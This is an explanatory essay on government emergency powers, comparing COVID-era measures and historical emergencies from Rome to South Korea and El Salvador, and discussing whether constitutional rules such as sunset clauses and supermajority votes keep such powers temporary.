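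Some emergency measures surely saved lives, but there is little evidence that violating democratic standards helped. In *Worth the Sacrifice?* (2020), Seraphine Maerz and three V-Dem colleagues compared countries' violations with their public health records and found no sign that governments that violated these standards did better. Later work by the same group also found no link between violations and lower death rates. This is not very surprising, because a government can close restaurants without lying about the number of deaths, and beating people for breaking a curfew does not stop them from infecting each other.

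These comparisons could be biased in either direction. Governments that censor the press can more easily hide deaths, which should make them look more successful than they were. They still did not look more successful than other governments, which strengthens the case against a benefit. But a government facing a worse outbreak may have been more likely to panic and break the rules, which would hide any benefit. The safest conclusion is that nobody has shown that the violations saved lives, and that the burden of proof should be on the governments that committed them.

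The 2021 report found that the pandemic had only a limited direct effect on democracy scores in its first year. This is consistent with Lührmann and Rooney's findings, because the effect they describe would be hard to see in a single year. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 70 of the governments that declared emergencies were democracies, and that 4 percent of democracies start a substantial decline in a normal year. We would expect about three of the 70 to do so at that rate, and about five if emergencies raised the rate to 7 percent. A difference of two countries is too small to notice when so much else was changing and democracy had already been declining in much of the world before 2020. Peltz would also have predicted little effect in established democracies, because the pandemic was a natural emergency in his sense.

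### What was left after the pandemic?

Most of the formal COVID-19 emergencies are over. The United States ended its national emergency in April 2023, and the World Health Organization declared the global emergency over the following month. Britain closed its contact-tracing app in April 2023, and Germany stopped running its own that June. Both apps stored people's contacts on their phones instead of in a central government database, so the state had less data to keep. Many of the surveillance tools that worried people in 2020 have turned out to be temporary, at least in countries where courts and journalists could ask what had happened to them.

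Some governments used emergency tools for other purposes. Singapore had promised to use its tracing system only to trace infections, but in January 2021 a minister told parliament that the police could use the data in criminal investigations. After public criticism, parliament restricted police use to serious crimes, and the government shut the system down in 2023.

A system for controlling disease can also be used to control protests. In June 2022, officials in the Chinese city of Zhengzhou changed the health codes on the phones of more than 1,300 bank customers from green to red, which restricted their travel even though they were not infected. Many of them had been trying to get their savings back from banks that had frozen their accounts, and some had planned to protest. The authorities punished five officials, and China shut down its national travel-tracking app that December.

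Israel went further than most democracies by letting its domestic security service, the Shin Bet, track infected people with phone data that it had collected to fight terrorism. The Supreme Court ruled in April 2020 that the government could not continue without a law authorizing the tracking. Parliament passed one, the court later narrowed the program, and the government stopped it in December 2021. The court reduced the government's discretion but not its technical ability to track people, because the Shin Bet kept the underlying database, which had existed before the pandemic.

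People can still face prosecution under emergency rules after an emergency ends. Thailand's government lifted its emergency decree in October 2022, after two and a half years. During that time it had charged more than a thousand people under the decree for taking part in protests, and many of them still had to go to court after it was lifted.

Hungary's government kept its emergency powers by changing the reason for them. Parliament ended the first period of rule by decree in June 2020, but the government declared a new emergency that autumn, and parliament kept extending it. In May 2022, with the pandemic emergency about to expire, Orbán's party amended the constitution to allow an emergency because of a war in a neighboring country, and the government immediately declared one over the war in Ukraine. It then used its decree powers for ordinary economic policy, such as new taxes on banks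 and energy companies. Parliament was still renewing this emergency in 2025, five years after it first let Orbán rule by decree during the pandemic.

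## Why did some historical emergencies end and others last?

The Roman Republic set limits in advance on how long emergency power could last. When the two consuls who normally ran the state could not handle a war or a riot, one of them appointed a dictator, usually at the Senate's request. The dictator received a specific task, such as defeating an invading army or holding an election, and had to step down when he finished it or after six months at the latest. According to Roman tradition, Cincinnatus rescued a trapped army in 458 BC and was back on his farm about two weeks later. Rome appointed no dictators between 202 BC and 82 BC, when the general Sulla revived the office after winning a civil war. His task was to write laws and restore the state, which could take as long as he liked, and his term had no limit. He killed many of his opponents before resigning voluntarily. Julius Caesar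 became dictator for eleven days in 49 BC, for ten years in 46 BC and for life in early 44 BC, and a group of senators killed him about a month later.

The army had changed more than the law. Cincinnatus's soldiers went home to their farms after a campaign, while Sulla's and Caesar's men depended on their general for land and money and would follow him against the Senate. Since written rules alone can't explain why an emergency ends, it helps to ask the same five questions about each case:

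- Who could end the emergency?
- Did elections and courts keep working?
- Was there an opposition able to win?
- Did the threat have a visible end?
- Did the security forces obey the executive?

### Britain and Weimar Germany

On August 24, 1939, a week before Germany invaded Poland, the British Parliament passed the Emergency Powers (Defence) Act in a single day. It let ministers make regulations on almost anything connected with the war. A second act in May 1940 let them direct anyone's labor and property. Under Regulation 18B, the home secretary detained about 1,800 people without trial, including the fascist leader Oswald Mosley.

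The courts gave these people little help. In *Liversidge v. Anderson* (1941), Britain's highest court ruled that judges could not examine whether the home secretary had reasonable grounds for a detention. Lord Atkin, the only dissenter, complained that his colleagues were "more executive minded than the executive."

Parliament was a better check. In autumn 1939, the government rewrote Regulation 18B after members objected to the first version. The act expired every year unless both houses asked for an extension, and either house could cancel a regulation. In May 1940, a debate about a failed campaign in Norway forced Neville Chamberlain out of office, even though his government held some of the widest powers in British history.

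Elections were only a partial check on the government. Parliament kept postponing the general election, so voters had no chance to replace the government between 1935 and 1945. The main parties also agreed not to run against each other in by-elections, though independents ran anyway and won several. After Germany surrendered, the Labour Party left the coalition, and in July 1945 it defeated Winston Churchill by a landslide. By then, the government had revoked Regulation 18B and dozens of others.

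Detention without trial ended within days of victory in Europe, but the scope of state power took about nine years to shrink. The new government wanted many of the economic controls, partly because shortages continued after the war, and in 1946 it began rationing bread, which no wartime government had done. People had to carry wartime identity cards until 1952, shortly after a senior judge criticized the police for demanding them during routine traffic stops. Meat rationing ended only in 1954.

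Germany's Weimar Republic, founded after the First World War, had a check that looked just as strong. The Reichstag, the national parliament, could cancel by a simple majority any measure the president took under Article 48 of the constitution. The article let him take whatever measures he considered necessary when public order was in serious danger, including using the army and suspending seven basic rights. Friedrich Ebert, the first president, used it more than 130 times, including during the violent unrest and hyperinflation of 1923. The republic survived, so many democrats had good reason to value the article.

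The Reichstag's power to cancel emergency decrees failed as a check in 1930. Chancellor Heinrich Brüning could not get his budget through the Reichstag, so President Paul von Hindenburg enacted it by decree. When the Reichstag voted to cancel the decree, Hindenburg used a separate power to dissolve the Reichstag and issued the decree again. In the election that followed, the Nazis went from 12 seats to 107.

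The Social Democrats learned that canceling a decree could lead to another election and even more Nazis in the Reichstag, so they stopped voting to overturn Brüning's cuts to wages and benefits, though they disliked them. In 1932, the Reichstag passed five laws, while Hindenburg issued about 60 emergency decrees. The Reichstag could still legally end the emergency, but most of its democratic members had become afraid to try.

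Article 48 also helped the executive take control of the police. In July 1932, Chancellor Franz von Papen used it to remove the elected government of Prussia, which had the country's largest police force. The Prussian ministers went to court instead of ordering the police to resist, and won a partial victory that changed little. Hitler had been chancellor for four weeks when an arsonist set fire to the Reichstag in February 1933. The next day, Hindenburg signed a decree suspending freedom of speech and assembly and the protection against arbitrary arrest. Police arrested thousands of Communists before the election in March, and the decree stayed in force until 1945.

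Brüning's defenders argue that somebody had to govern when parliament couldn't. This is persuasive for the second half of 1932, when Nazis and Communists together held more than half the seats and agreed on little except hostility to the republic. It is less persuasive for July 1930, when the parties that had governed together until March still had a majority. Rule by decree spared them the unpopular compromises a new coalition would have required.

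Britain's emergency also had a clearer end point, because everyone could tell when Germany had surrendered. Hindenburg, by contrast, was using a power meant for riots and rebellions to manage an economic depression, and nobody could say how low unemployment had to fall before normal lawmaking should resume.

### India and Turkey

In June 1975, an Indian court canceled Prime Minister Indira Gandhi's election to parliament after finding that she had broken campaign rules. Opposition leaders called for mass protests until she resigned. Thirteen days after the ruling, the president declared a national emergency at her request, citing "internal disturbance."

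Gandhi argued that the protesters were trying to overthrow an elected government. She pointed out that one of their leaders, Jayaprakash Narayan, had urged soldiers and police to refuse illegal orders. Her supporters credited the emergency with lower inflation, fewer strikes and trains that ran on time. Her government detained more than 100,000 people without trial and censored the press. Officials pressured millions of people, many of them poor, into sterilization.

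Almost every institution that could have stopped Indira Gandhi gave way. India's Supreme Court ruled by four votes to one that detainees could not challenge their detention, even if the police had acted illegally. With many opposition members in jail, parliament postponed the election due in early 1976. It also amended the constitution to prevent judges from reviewing declarations of emergency.

In January 1977, Gandhi called an election. Her reasons remain disputed, but she probably expected to win. Censorship may have made it harder for her to learn how unpopular she was. She released her main opponents, several of whom merged their parties to run against her. In March, they won a clear majority, and she lost her own seat. Her outgoing government ended the emergency, and she left office without asking the army to intervene.

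The winners of India's 1977 election made it harder to repeat the Emergency of 1975–77. A 1978 constitutional amendment replaced "internal disturbance" with "armed rebellion" as a ground for declaring an emergency, and required both houses of parliament to approve a declaration within a month by a two-thirds vote. Both houses must vote again every six months to extend the emergency, and the lower house can end it at any time by a simple majority. The government can no longer suspend the right to life and personal liberty, even during an emergency. Judges also regained the power to review declarations.

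These limits apply only to a formal national emergency. The Israel Democracy Institute reports that Prime Minister Narendra Modi, who took office in 2014, has used other emergency powers, particularly in opposition-governed states. The president, acting for Modi's government, has also issued so many orders that the institute regards them as undeclared rule by decree. Modi's supporters can reply that he has won three national elections and the Supreme Court upheld the most controversial of these measures, the removal of Jammu and Kashmir's autonomy.

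Turkey's emergency began with a much more obvious danger. On the night of July 15, 2016, rebel soldiers bombed parliament, and about 250 people died resisting the coup. Every party in parliament condemned it. The government blamed followers of Fethullah Gülen, a cleric living in the United States, who denied ordering the attack. Defenders of the emergency argued that a secret network had spent years placing members in the army, courts and police, so ordinary disciplinary procedures would be too slow.

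This argument could justify a rapid purge of the army, but it gave the emergency no natural end. A secret network has no headquarters to capture, and arresting one member may suggest that there are others. Parliament could have lifted the emergency, but Erdoğan's party had a majority and extended it seven times. In October 2016, after two of its judges had been arrested and dismissed, the Constitutional Court decided that it could not review emergency decrees.

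Turks continued to vote, but under worse conditions. A leading Kurdish politician, Selahattin Demirtaş, ran for president from prison in 2018. According to the Israel Democracy Institute, the government also removed elected local officials, mostly in Kurdish areas, and limited political activity and debate before the 2017 referendum that created a powerful presidency. The referendum passed with about 51.4 percent of the vote, so a swing of one and a half points would have defeated it.

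Erdoğan let the emergency expire in July 2018, shortly after winning election to the new presidency. The new constitution allowed him to issue decrees without an emergency. Within days of the expiry, parliament passed a law that allowed provincial governors to restrict people's movements for up to 15 days and the government to keep firing public employees for another three years. In March 2025, the authorities used ordinary criminal law to jail Ekrem İmamoğlu, Istanbul's mayor and Erdoğan's main rival, on corruption charges that he denies.

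In both countries, the leader effectively decided when the emergency would end, the highest court refused to intervene, and the security forces that remained in service obeyed. The order of events differed. Gandhi faced a united opposition at the polls before she had built a system that could protect her from defeat, while Erdoğan changed the constitution first, with support from a nationalist party that might otherwise have opposed him. Luck also mattered, because Gandhi could have waited another year, and a few hundred thousand Turkish voters could have voted differently.

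### South Korea and El Salvador

President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law, which put the army in charge of public order, at 10:28 p.m. on December 3, 2024. About 1,900 police officers blocked the National Assembly, and more than 200 soldiers entered the grounds around midnight, according to a timeline on I-CONnect, a constitutional law blog. The martial law command banned all political activity, including the Assembly's. Some lawmakers climbed over the walls to get in.

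South Korea's National Assembly can lift martial law by a majority of all its members, or 151 of 300. The Constitutional Court later found, in a verdict translated in Korea Pro's *Full text* (2025), that President Yoon had ordered commanders to break down the doors and drag people out before enough members had arrived. But 190 lawmakers reached the chamber and voted unanimously to lift martial law, which ended after about six hours.

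Yoon claimed that the opposition had paralyzed the government by abusing its majority. The court agreed that the opposition's 22 impeachment motions against officials had raised concerns about political misuse, and it criticized the Assembly for failing to compromise. But only two of those proceedings were active the night he declared martial law, the laws he objected to had not taken effect, and the full Assembly had not yet voted on the next year's budget. Yoon also said he had meant the declaration only as a warning. The court held that no such kind of martial law exists, and that a president's personal sense of crisis is not enough to justify declaring martial law, as the Korean judge Hong (2025) explains in *South Korea's Presidential Impeachment Decision Is Worth Reading*.

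The lawmakers had the legal power to end martial law, but they had to get into the building to use it. The court concluded that they succeeded only because citizens resisted and soldiers and police carried out their orders passively. The Israel Democracy Institute also credits parliamentary staff. If a few hundred soldiers had been more willing to use force, martial law might have continued under the same constitution.

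Woo Won-shik, then the Assembly's speaker, similarly argued that because the constitution lets the Assembly lift martial law but does not require its approval to declare it, a president can keep martial law in force by preventing lawmakers from meeting. Woo said this had led to the idea of besieging the Assembly and arresting him, according to Lee (2026), in *Assembly speaker vows to reform 'outdated' Constitution with local election referendum*.

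Most members of Yoon's party boycotted the first impeachment vote, causing it to fail. A week later, at least a dozen of them voted with the opposition, and the Assembly suspended Yoon by 204 votes to 85. He then used presidential security officers "like a private army" to resist arrest, in the words of a judge quoted in KIOS's *South Korean court sentences ex-President Yoon to 7 years in prison* (2026). All eight members of the Constitutional Court voted to remove him in April 2025, and his liberal rival, Lee Jae Myung, won the election that June.

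The criminal cases against Yoon continue. In July 2026, the Supreme Court upheld a seven-year sentence for obstructing his arrest, bypassing his cabinet and falsifying the martial law proclamation, according to the Los Angeles Times' *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon* (2026). On December 4, an appeals court sentenced him to 23 years, down from 30, for sending drones over North Korea to create a pretext for martial law. Courts rarely find that a president tried to create the crisis he wanted to use. Yoon says the flights were a legitimate response to North Korean provocations, including balloons carrying trash. He is also appealing a life sentence for insurrection, with a ruling due in January, according to The Straits Times' *South Korea court reduces Yoon's jail sentence in North Korea drone case*.

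South Korea has not yet changed the rule that Woo complained about. In May 2026, six parties proposed a constitutional amendment under which martial law would lapse unless the Assembly approved it within 48 hours. The amendment failed because Yoon's former party boycotted the vote (The Standard, *South Korea parliament drops constitutional amendment vote tied to martial law*). In November, a new speaker said the Assembly would lead another attempt at constitutional revision (Park, 2026, *National Assembly to lead constitutional revision, speaker says*).

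El Salvador's emergency has lasted more than four and a half years. On March 26, 2022, gangs killed 62 people, according to América TeVé's *Congreso salvadoreño aprueba nueva prórroga del régimen de excepción* (2026). The next day, the legislature suspended constitutional rights at President Nayib Bukele's request. The suspension let police hold people for 15 days without a hearing, up from 72 hours, and intercept messages without a court order. The decree, published by the Asamblea Legislativa de El Salvador (2022), cited a human rights treaty that permits such measures only for as long as the situation strictly requires.

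El Salvador's constitution limits each suspension to 30 days but allows further ones while the original conditions persist. On November 24, 2026, lawmakers voted 57 to 1 for the 57th extension, which runs until December 26, according to Diario Digital Cronio's *Asamblea extiende el régimen de excepción en El Salvador* (2026). The emergency is now slightly narrower on paper, because the first decree also suspended freedom of assembly and association and the current one does not.

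El Salvador's government says it has detained more than 93,694 people, about 1.5 percent of the population, and that courts have convicted more than 12,500, or about 13 for every 100 detained. Both totals come from Infobae's *El Salvador prorrogó el régimen de excepción ante alertas por reclutamiento* (2026).

Supporters of El Salvador's state of exception have a strong case. The country's homicide rate, once among the world's highest, peaked at 105 per 100,000 people in 2015. The official rate is now 1.3, according to El Metropolitano Digital's *Asamblea aprueba la prórroga número 50 del régimen de excepción* (2026). People in La Campanera, a neighborhood that gangs used to control, told Canal 12 that they could move around with less fear. Even a leading critic, Juan Pappier of Human Rights Watch, told a US congressional commission that Salvadorans consistently report feeling safer (*Statement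 of Juan Pappier*, 2026). For someone who could not cross a gang boundary to visit her mother, the emergency increased freedom of movement because the state could finally enforce its own laws.

However, the emergency did not cause the whole decline. El Salvador Now's *El Salvador must end the state of exception, Human Rights Watch says* (2026) notes that murders had been falling since 2016. By 2021, the rate was about 18 per 100,000, so roughly five sixths of the fall from the 2015 peak came before the emergency. The rate then fell by more than nine tenths from that level. The US Treasury alleged in 2021 that Bukele's officials had made a secret deal with gang leaders, which he denied. If the allegation is true, part of the earlier progress depended on a deal that the gangs could break.

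The harm is also large. Amnesty International (2026) found that police had arrested many people without a warrant or a prior investigation. Diario Co Latino's *Nuevas Ideas prórroga régimen de excepción un mes más* (2026) reports that the group Socorro Jurídico Humanitario counts at least 580 deaths in state custody and says that 94 percent of the dead did not fit the profile of a gang member. Amnesty counted fewer deaths, at least 470 up to July. In March, a panel of international jurists found reasonable grounds to believe that crimes against humanity were taking place, according to LatinNews' *El Salvador* (2026).

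Bukele says that police everywhere make mistakes, that the courts will release innocent people, and that 8,000 are already free. But Pappier argues that many detainees have little chance of a fair hearing because judges lack independence and public defenders have too many cases. In August 2025, lawmakers allowed pre-trial detention of up to five years for people accused of belonging to criminal organizations, according to Human Rights Watch's *World Report 2026: El Salvador* (2026). That change is in ordinary law, so it would remain in force after the emergency ends.

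Only the ruling party can realistically end the emergency. In 2021, its lawmakers replaced the country's top constitutional judges, and the new judges let Bukele run again despite a constitutional ban on immediate re-election. He won about 85 percent of the vote in 2024. Infobae's *El Salvador suma una nueva extensión de régimen de excepción* (2026) reports that a deputy from his party cited a poll in which 95 percent of people supported the government's security policies. Some people may be afraid to criticize the government to a pollster, but the policy is clearly popular, and an opposition that promised to end it would probably lose votes.

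The government's reasons for continuing the emergency also make it hard to say when the threat will be over. They now include encrypted messages, gang members abroad and teenagers who copy gang symbols. Supporters can fairly argue that gangs might regroup if the pressure ended too soon. But if low and high murder rates both justify keeping the emergency, no murder rate can end it. If the government meant the measures to be temporary, it could name the conditions for lifting them.

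Bukele never had to send soldiers to stop lawmakers from ending this emergency, because nearly all the lawmakers supported it. In South Korea, Yoon's opposition held 192 of the Assembly's 300 seats. South Korean lawmakers had no stronger constitutional power to end an emergency than El Salvador's lawmakers did, but they wanted to use it.

### France: an emergency that ended and partly stayed

France's emergency of 2015 to 2017 ended even though the government could legally have asked for another extension. The cabinet could declare an emergency for 12 days, after which only parliament could extend it. Courts stayed open but upheld many of the measures. In December 2015, the Constitutional Council upheld the government's power to put people under house arrest, but in February 2016 it struck down a rule that let police copy data from computers during searches.

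It was hard to decide when terrorism had become rare enough to end France's state of emergency, because no politician wanted to lift it just before another attack. On July 14, 2016, President François Hollande announced that it would end later that month. That evening, a man drove a truck into a crowd in Nice and killed 86 people, and parliament extended the emergency instead.

French voters elected a new president and parliament in 2017, while the emergency was still in force. Emmanuel Macron won the presidency and let the emergency expire that November, once a law keeping milder versions of its powers was in place. Among other things, the law let officials close places of worship and restrict the movements of people they suspected. These powers were due to expire in 2020, but parliament postponed the date and then made them permanent in 2021.

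Macron's government argued that the danger would last for years, so clear powers in ordinary law were better than an emergency that parliament kept renewing. This argument has some merit, since the new law targeted terrorism more narrowly than the emergency had. Critics replied that officials could now restrict people who had committed no crime, with no emergency to justify it. A permanent law also lacks the regular renewals that draw attention to an emergency.

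### Comparing the answers

The table gives short answers for the eight cases, with Rome split in two because its dictatorship changed so much.

| Case | Who could end it? | Did elections and courts work? | Could an opposition win? | Visible end to the threat? | Did the forces obey? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rome before Sulla | The dictator, within six months | Mostly | Yes, in yearly elections | Usually | Yes |
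| Sulla and Caesar | The dictator alone | Under his control | No | No | Yes, out of personal loyalty |
| Britain | Government or Parliament | Elections postponed, courts deferred | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Weimar Germany | President or Reichstag, which he could dissolve | Until early 1933 | Yes, but the Nazis gained most | No | Yes |
| India | In practice, Gandhi | Election postponed, top court deferred | Yes, once released | No | Yes |
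| Turkey | President's party | Unfair votes, top court deferred | Barely | No | Yes, after the failed coup |
| South Korea | Assembly | Yes | Yes | No real emergency | Only partly |
| El Salvador | Ruling party | Votes held, courts not independent | No | No | Yes |
| France | Government or parliament | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

The security forces' response, shown in the last column, explains South Korea's quick reversal but little else, because they obeyed in nearly every other case, whether or not the emergency ended. Independent courts also seem less decisive than one might expect. The highest courts in Britain and India both failed to protect detainees, yet both emergencies ended. South Korea's Constitutional Court was important, but it ruled four months after martial law ended, and its main effect was to remove a president who might have tried again.

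Britain's emergency was easier to end because the threat was visibly over. Once Germany had surrendered, ministers could hardly justify detaining Nazi sympathizers by citing fear of an invasion. But the emergencies in India and France ended without that advantage, and France seems to have managed it by keeping some of the powers.

The clearest difference between emergencies that ended and those that lasted is whether someone outside the leader's circle could take power and wanted to undo the emergency. Both conditions are necessary. Weimar's most successful opposition party wanted to destroy the republic, and Britain's Labour government kept the economic controls it found useful. Legal authority to end the emergency mattered mainly when the people who held it were willing and able to use it.

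Explaining a long emergency by the opposition's weakness risks circular reasoning, because a long emergency can itself destroy the opposition. It would be better to judge the opposition's strength as it was before the declaration, but even this can mislead. In early 1975, Gandhi's party held about two thirds of the seats in the lower house, and few observers would have predicted that she would lose her own seat two years later.

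These cases also can't show how often emergencies end or last. They are famous ones, chosen in pairs because they turned out differently, so the fairly even split between good and bad outcomes is a result of how they were chosen. Eight cases are also far too few to test five yes-or-no questions, which have 32 possible combinations of answers. A proper test would take a random sample of declared emergencies, answer the five questions using only what people knew on the day of each declaration, and then check which answers predicted whether the emergency ended.

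## Can rules written in advance keep emergency powers temporary?

India's parliament rewrote the rules for national emergencies in 1978 to try to bind future prime ministers. Most countries have such rules, which limit who can declare an emergency, what powers the government gains or how long they last. The rules seem to work best when the powers end automatically and the executive needs other people's votes to extend them. But governments often get around the rules by using a different law. Studies of the parts of constitutions that deal with emergencies have also produced some awkward results.

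### Do wider powers save lives?

A government with emergency powers can take over private boats after a flood or order doctors into the affected area, so it might save more people. Bjørnskov and Voigt (2022), in *Emergencies*, tested this with natural disasters in 122 countries from 1990 to 2011. They used up to 1,511 observations, each covering one country in one year, and left out disasters that affected less than one person in a thousand. Governments declared a state of emergency in 23 percent of these cases.

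The study compared disaster deaths under different constitutions, adjusting for factors including the number of people affected, the previous year's deaths, and the country's income, population and type of government. It described the constitutions using the two halves of the INEP, which score how easily a government can declare an emergency and how much power it then gains.

More people died in countries whose constitutions gave the executive more power, and the power to suspend rights accounted for most of this link. How easily an emergency could be declared had no clear link to deaths overall, but easier declaration was associated with more deaths in large floods and earthquakes.

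Bjørnskov and Voigt also report that basic rights suffered more where governments could declare an emergency more easily, especially after severe disasters. In their detailed results, however, they link heavier repression after such disasters to the powers governments gained. Permissive constitutions seem to go with worse treatment of people, but it is hard to tell whether this is due to the ease of declaring an emergency or the powers gained by doing so.

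Their preferred explanation is that governments use disasters as a pretext. They interpret their estimates as causal, partly because countries where disasters affect more people do not have more permissive constitutions. This makes it unlikely that frequent disasters led drafters to grant more power.

The study doesn't rule out other explanations, because constitutions rarely change and it therefore mostly compares different countries rather than the same country under different rules. Leaders who write themselves wide powers may also neglect hospitals and building inspections, which would lead to more disaster deaths whatever the constitution allowed. Adjusting for the number of people affected could make the comparison less reliable, because disaster databases can count evacuated people as affected. A government that evacuates a coastal city before a cyclone would then have many affected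 people and few deaths.

The results were also the same whether or not the government had declared an emergency. If suspending rights causes deaths, they should rise mainly after a declaration, when the government can legally suspend those rights. Bjørnskov and Voigt note that their estimates for declared emergencies are imprecise, perhaps because some governments use the powers well and others abuse them. But the result also fits a simpler explanation, that a permissive constitution is a sign of bad government and does little harm itself.

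Earlier studies of repression disagree. According to Bjørnskov and Voigt's summary, Christian Davenport (1996) found that governments repressed less if their constitutions mentioned emergency powers at all. Linda Camp Keith and Steven Poe (2004) found more human rights abuses where emergency provisions placed tighter limits on the executive. They studied domestic unrest, which could explain part of the difference from the disaster results. Countries may also write strict rules because they have a history of abuse, which would make the rules look harmful even if they helped.

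### What do unlawful emergencies tell us?

Governments can also ignore the rules. *Unconstitutional States of Emergency* (Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali, 2022) examined 853 emergency declarations and classified 115, about 13 percent, as unlawful. A government could break the law by declaring an emergency improperly, exceeding its powers during it or continuing it for too long. Autocracies were more likely to do so than democracies, and unlawful emergencies were more common after political turmoil than after natural disasters.

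Bjørnskov and colleagues found that, among 97 emergencies governments declared over domestic events, unlawful ones were more common where a second chamber of parliament had to approve the declaration. At the rate in the full dataset, only about 13 of the 97 would be unlawful. The actual number is probably higher, since turmoil makes unlawful emergencies more likely, but a handful of countries could still produce the result.

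Strict approval rules may lead to more unlawful emergencies, because a president who expects the senate to refuse has a reason not to ask. But more unlawful emergencies do not necessarily mean more abuse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a group of lenient countries and a group of strict ones each want to declare 100 emergencies, 20 of them unjustified. Governments in the lenient group can act alone, so all 100 are lawful. In the strict group, a second chamber approves the 80 justified emergencies and would reject the other 20, so governments give up on 10 and declare 10 illegally. The unlawful share is zero in the lenient group and 11 percent (10 of 90) in the strict group, even though the strict group has half as many unjustified emergencies.

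The pandemic reversed the usual difference between regimes. Bjørnskov and Voigt (2026), in *Covid and the Constitution*, found that unlawful emergencies were substantially more likely among democracies. Better rule of law also went with a higher risk, a surprising result that makes more sense given who decides that a government has broken the law.

In March 2020, Spain's government imposed a lockdown under a "state of alarm," which it could declare for 15 days without asking parliament. In July 2021, the Constitutional Court ruled by six votes to five that such severe restrictions required a different kind of emergency, which parliament must authorize first. The ruling depended on Spain having detailed rules and judges willing to enforce them. A country with neither could have imposed a much harsher lockdown without any court ruling against it. The ruling also came more than a year after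 the lockdown ended, so it could guide future governments but not protect anyone in 2020.

Strict rules and active courts don't fully explain why governments act unlawfully in emergencies, though. Bjørnskov and Voigt found that more permissive provisions also raised the risk of unlawful behavior during the pandemic. In the earlier study, unlawful emergencies were more common where constitutions listed more grounds for declaring one. One possible reason is that permissive rules lead governments to declare emergencies casually, and some then ignore the limits that remain.

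### Expiry dates and votes

Many laws detail how an emergency begins but not how it ends, a gap that an article from Temple University calls an "exit problem." A sunset clause is the obvious solution, but its effect depends on who can renew the powers.

In the United States, Section 702 lapsed in 2026 because a divided Congress could not agree to renew it. In El Salvador, an emergency with a 30-day limit has been extended 57 times because the president's party controls the legislature. Egypt's 2014 constitution limits an emergency to three months and allows one extension of the same length if two thirds of parliament agree. President Sisi nevertheless kept the country under emergency rule almost continuously from April 2017 to October 2021. Each time the six months ran out, his government let the emergency lapse briefly and then declared a new one.

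Requiring a vote at the start can prevent some declarations of emergency, at least after natural disasters. But a low number of declarations can be misleading. According to an essay on Verfassungsblog, a constitutional law site, Mexico's congress and courts both oversee emergency powers, and the government has declared an emergency only once, in 1942. Yet Mexican governments have sent soldiers to fight drug cartels since 2006 without declaring an emergency, and thousands of people have died.

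The law professor Bruce Ackerman proposed a stricter version in *The Emergency Constitution* (2004). The executive could act alone for a week or two, until the legislature had time to meet. A simple majority could then extend the emergency for two months. The next two months would require 60 percent of the votes, the two after that 70 percent, and every later extension 80 percent. The executive would soon need support from the opposition, which could refuse if the danger had passed. Ackerman also wanted the opposition to control the committees that oversee the emergency, so that it would know enough to decide whether to extend it.

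Such a rule might have made a large difference in Turkey. Erdoğan's party and its nationalist allies held about 65 percent of the seats in parliament, so by the end of 2016, several months before the referendum on the presidency, he would have needed votes from other parties to extend the emergency. If the rule counted a share of all members, arresting opponents would not have helped him, because a missing vote would count against the emergency. Under South Korea's rule, a missing vote helps the president, because lawmakers have to vote to end martial law, not to extend it.

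Requiring rising majorities for extensions would not have stopped El Salvador's emergency, since 57 of the 60 lawmakers voted for the latest one. In France, 489 of the 577 members of the National Assembly, also more than 80 percent, voted to extend the emergency in July 2016. The proposal protects the opposition better than it protects unpopular minorities, such as suspected gang members or young Muslims, whom both government and opposition may be willing to search or detain. It also lets just over a fifth of the legislature end emergency powers during a real war, although a majority could still pass ordinary laws to fight the war.

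A government may also avoid the emergency procedure. South Africa's constitution requires a majority for the first extension of a state of emergency and 60 percent for later ones. In March 2020, the government instead declared a "state of disaster" under an ordinary law that let a minister extend it a month at a time without a vote in parliament. The state of disaster lasted just over two years. Britain's Parliament put a two-year limit on most of its Coronavirus Act, but ministers ordered England's lockdowns under a 1984 public health law. A strict emergency procedure therefore has limited use if ordinary law offers the same powers with fewer conditions.

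### Acting outside the law

Legal theorists disagree about whether law can control an emergency at all. Some regard emergency powers as part of the legal system, while others think an emergency is fundamentally outside it and that constitutional approval merely acknowledges the limits of law (Antal, 2025).

The law professor Oren Gross argued in *Chaos and Rules* (2003) that officials facing a catastrophe should sometimes break the law openly and then ask the public to judge them. The public could approve by reelecting them or supporting a law that protects them from lawsuits, or it could let prosecutors put them on trial. Gross worries mainly that emergency powers tend to spread into normal law. If an official admits that torturing a prisoner was illegal, no later government can cite it as a lawful precedent. The risk of prison should also discourage officials from acting unless they are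 convinced they have no choice.

President Abraham Lincoln came close to this model in 1861, when he suspended the right to challenge detention in court and then asked Congress to approve what he had done. Congress did so in 1863 and gave officials a defense against lawsuits. President George W. Bush kept his surveillance program secret, so for years the public could not judge it. In 2008, Congress gave immunity from lawsuits to the phone companies that had helped, and no senior official faced prosecution for the program.

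South Korea held President Yoon to account, but his attempt to impose martial law had already failed. If his soldiers had arrested the lawmakers, he would probably not have faced an independent court the next year. Under Gross's proposal, officials therefore seem most likely to be punished when their abuse of power fails. The majority would also be judging measures that may have harmed only a minority. Researchers could test how well the proposal works by tracing what happened to the officials responsible for the 115 unlawful emergencies.

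In 1922, the German jurist Carl Schmitt defined the sovereign as whoever decides on the exception. He meant that someone has to decide when normal law stops applying, and that no rule can settle this in advance. He defended the national government's takeover of Prussia in court in 1932 and joined the Nazi Party the next year. In *The Executive Unbound* (2010), Posner and Vermeule agree that law does little to restrain a modern executive, but argue that elections and public opinion do restrain it.

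Some of the evidence supports those who doubt that written rules can keep emergency powers temporary. Emergency constitutions are about equally permissive in democracies and autocracies, and Indian voters removed Indira Gandhi in 1977 after the courts had failed to restrain her.

Law can help people act together even when it can't force a president to obey. In South Korea, lawmakers, soldiers and citizens all knew that 151 votes would end martial law. When 190 lawmakers voted that night, soldiers had a clear reason to go home. Without the rule, the vote would have been only a protest, and each officer would have had to guess whether the others would keep following orders.

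### The US National Emergencies Act

In 1973, a Senate committee found that the United States still had four outdated national emergencies in force, as Little explains on History.com. The oldest dated from the banking crisis of 1933. More than 470 federal laws gave the president extra powers in an emergency. In 1976, Congress passed the National Emergencies Act, which ended the old emergencies and set rules for new ones.

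Under the National Emergencies Act, the president can declare a national emergency without defining the term or asking for approval. He has to name the laws he will use and publish the declaration. The emergency ends after a year unless he renews it, and Congress is supposed to consider ending it every six months. The most important limit was that simple majorities in both houses could end an emergency without the president's signature.

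That limit lasted seven years. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), a case about a deportation, the Supreme Court ruled that Congress cannot make legally binding decisions without giving the president a chance to veto them. Congress then amended the act, so ending an emergency against the president's will now takes a two-thirds vote in both houses.

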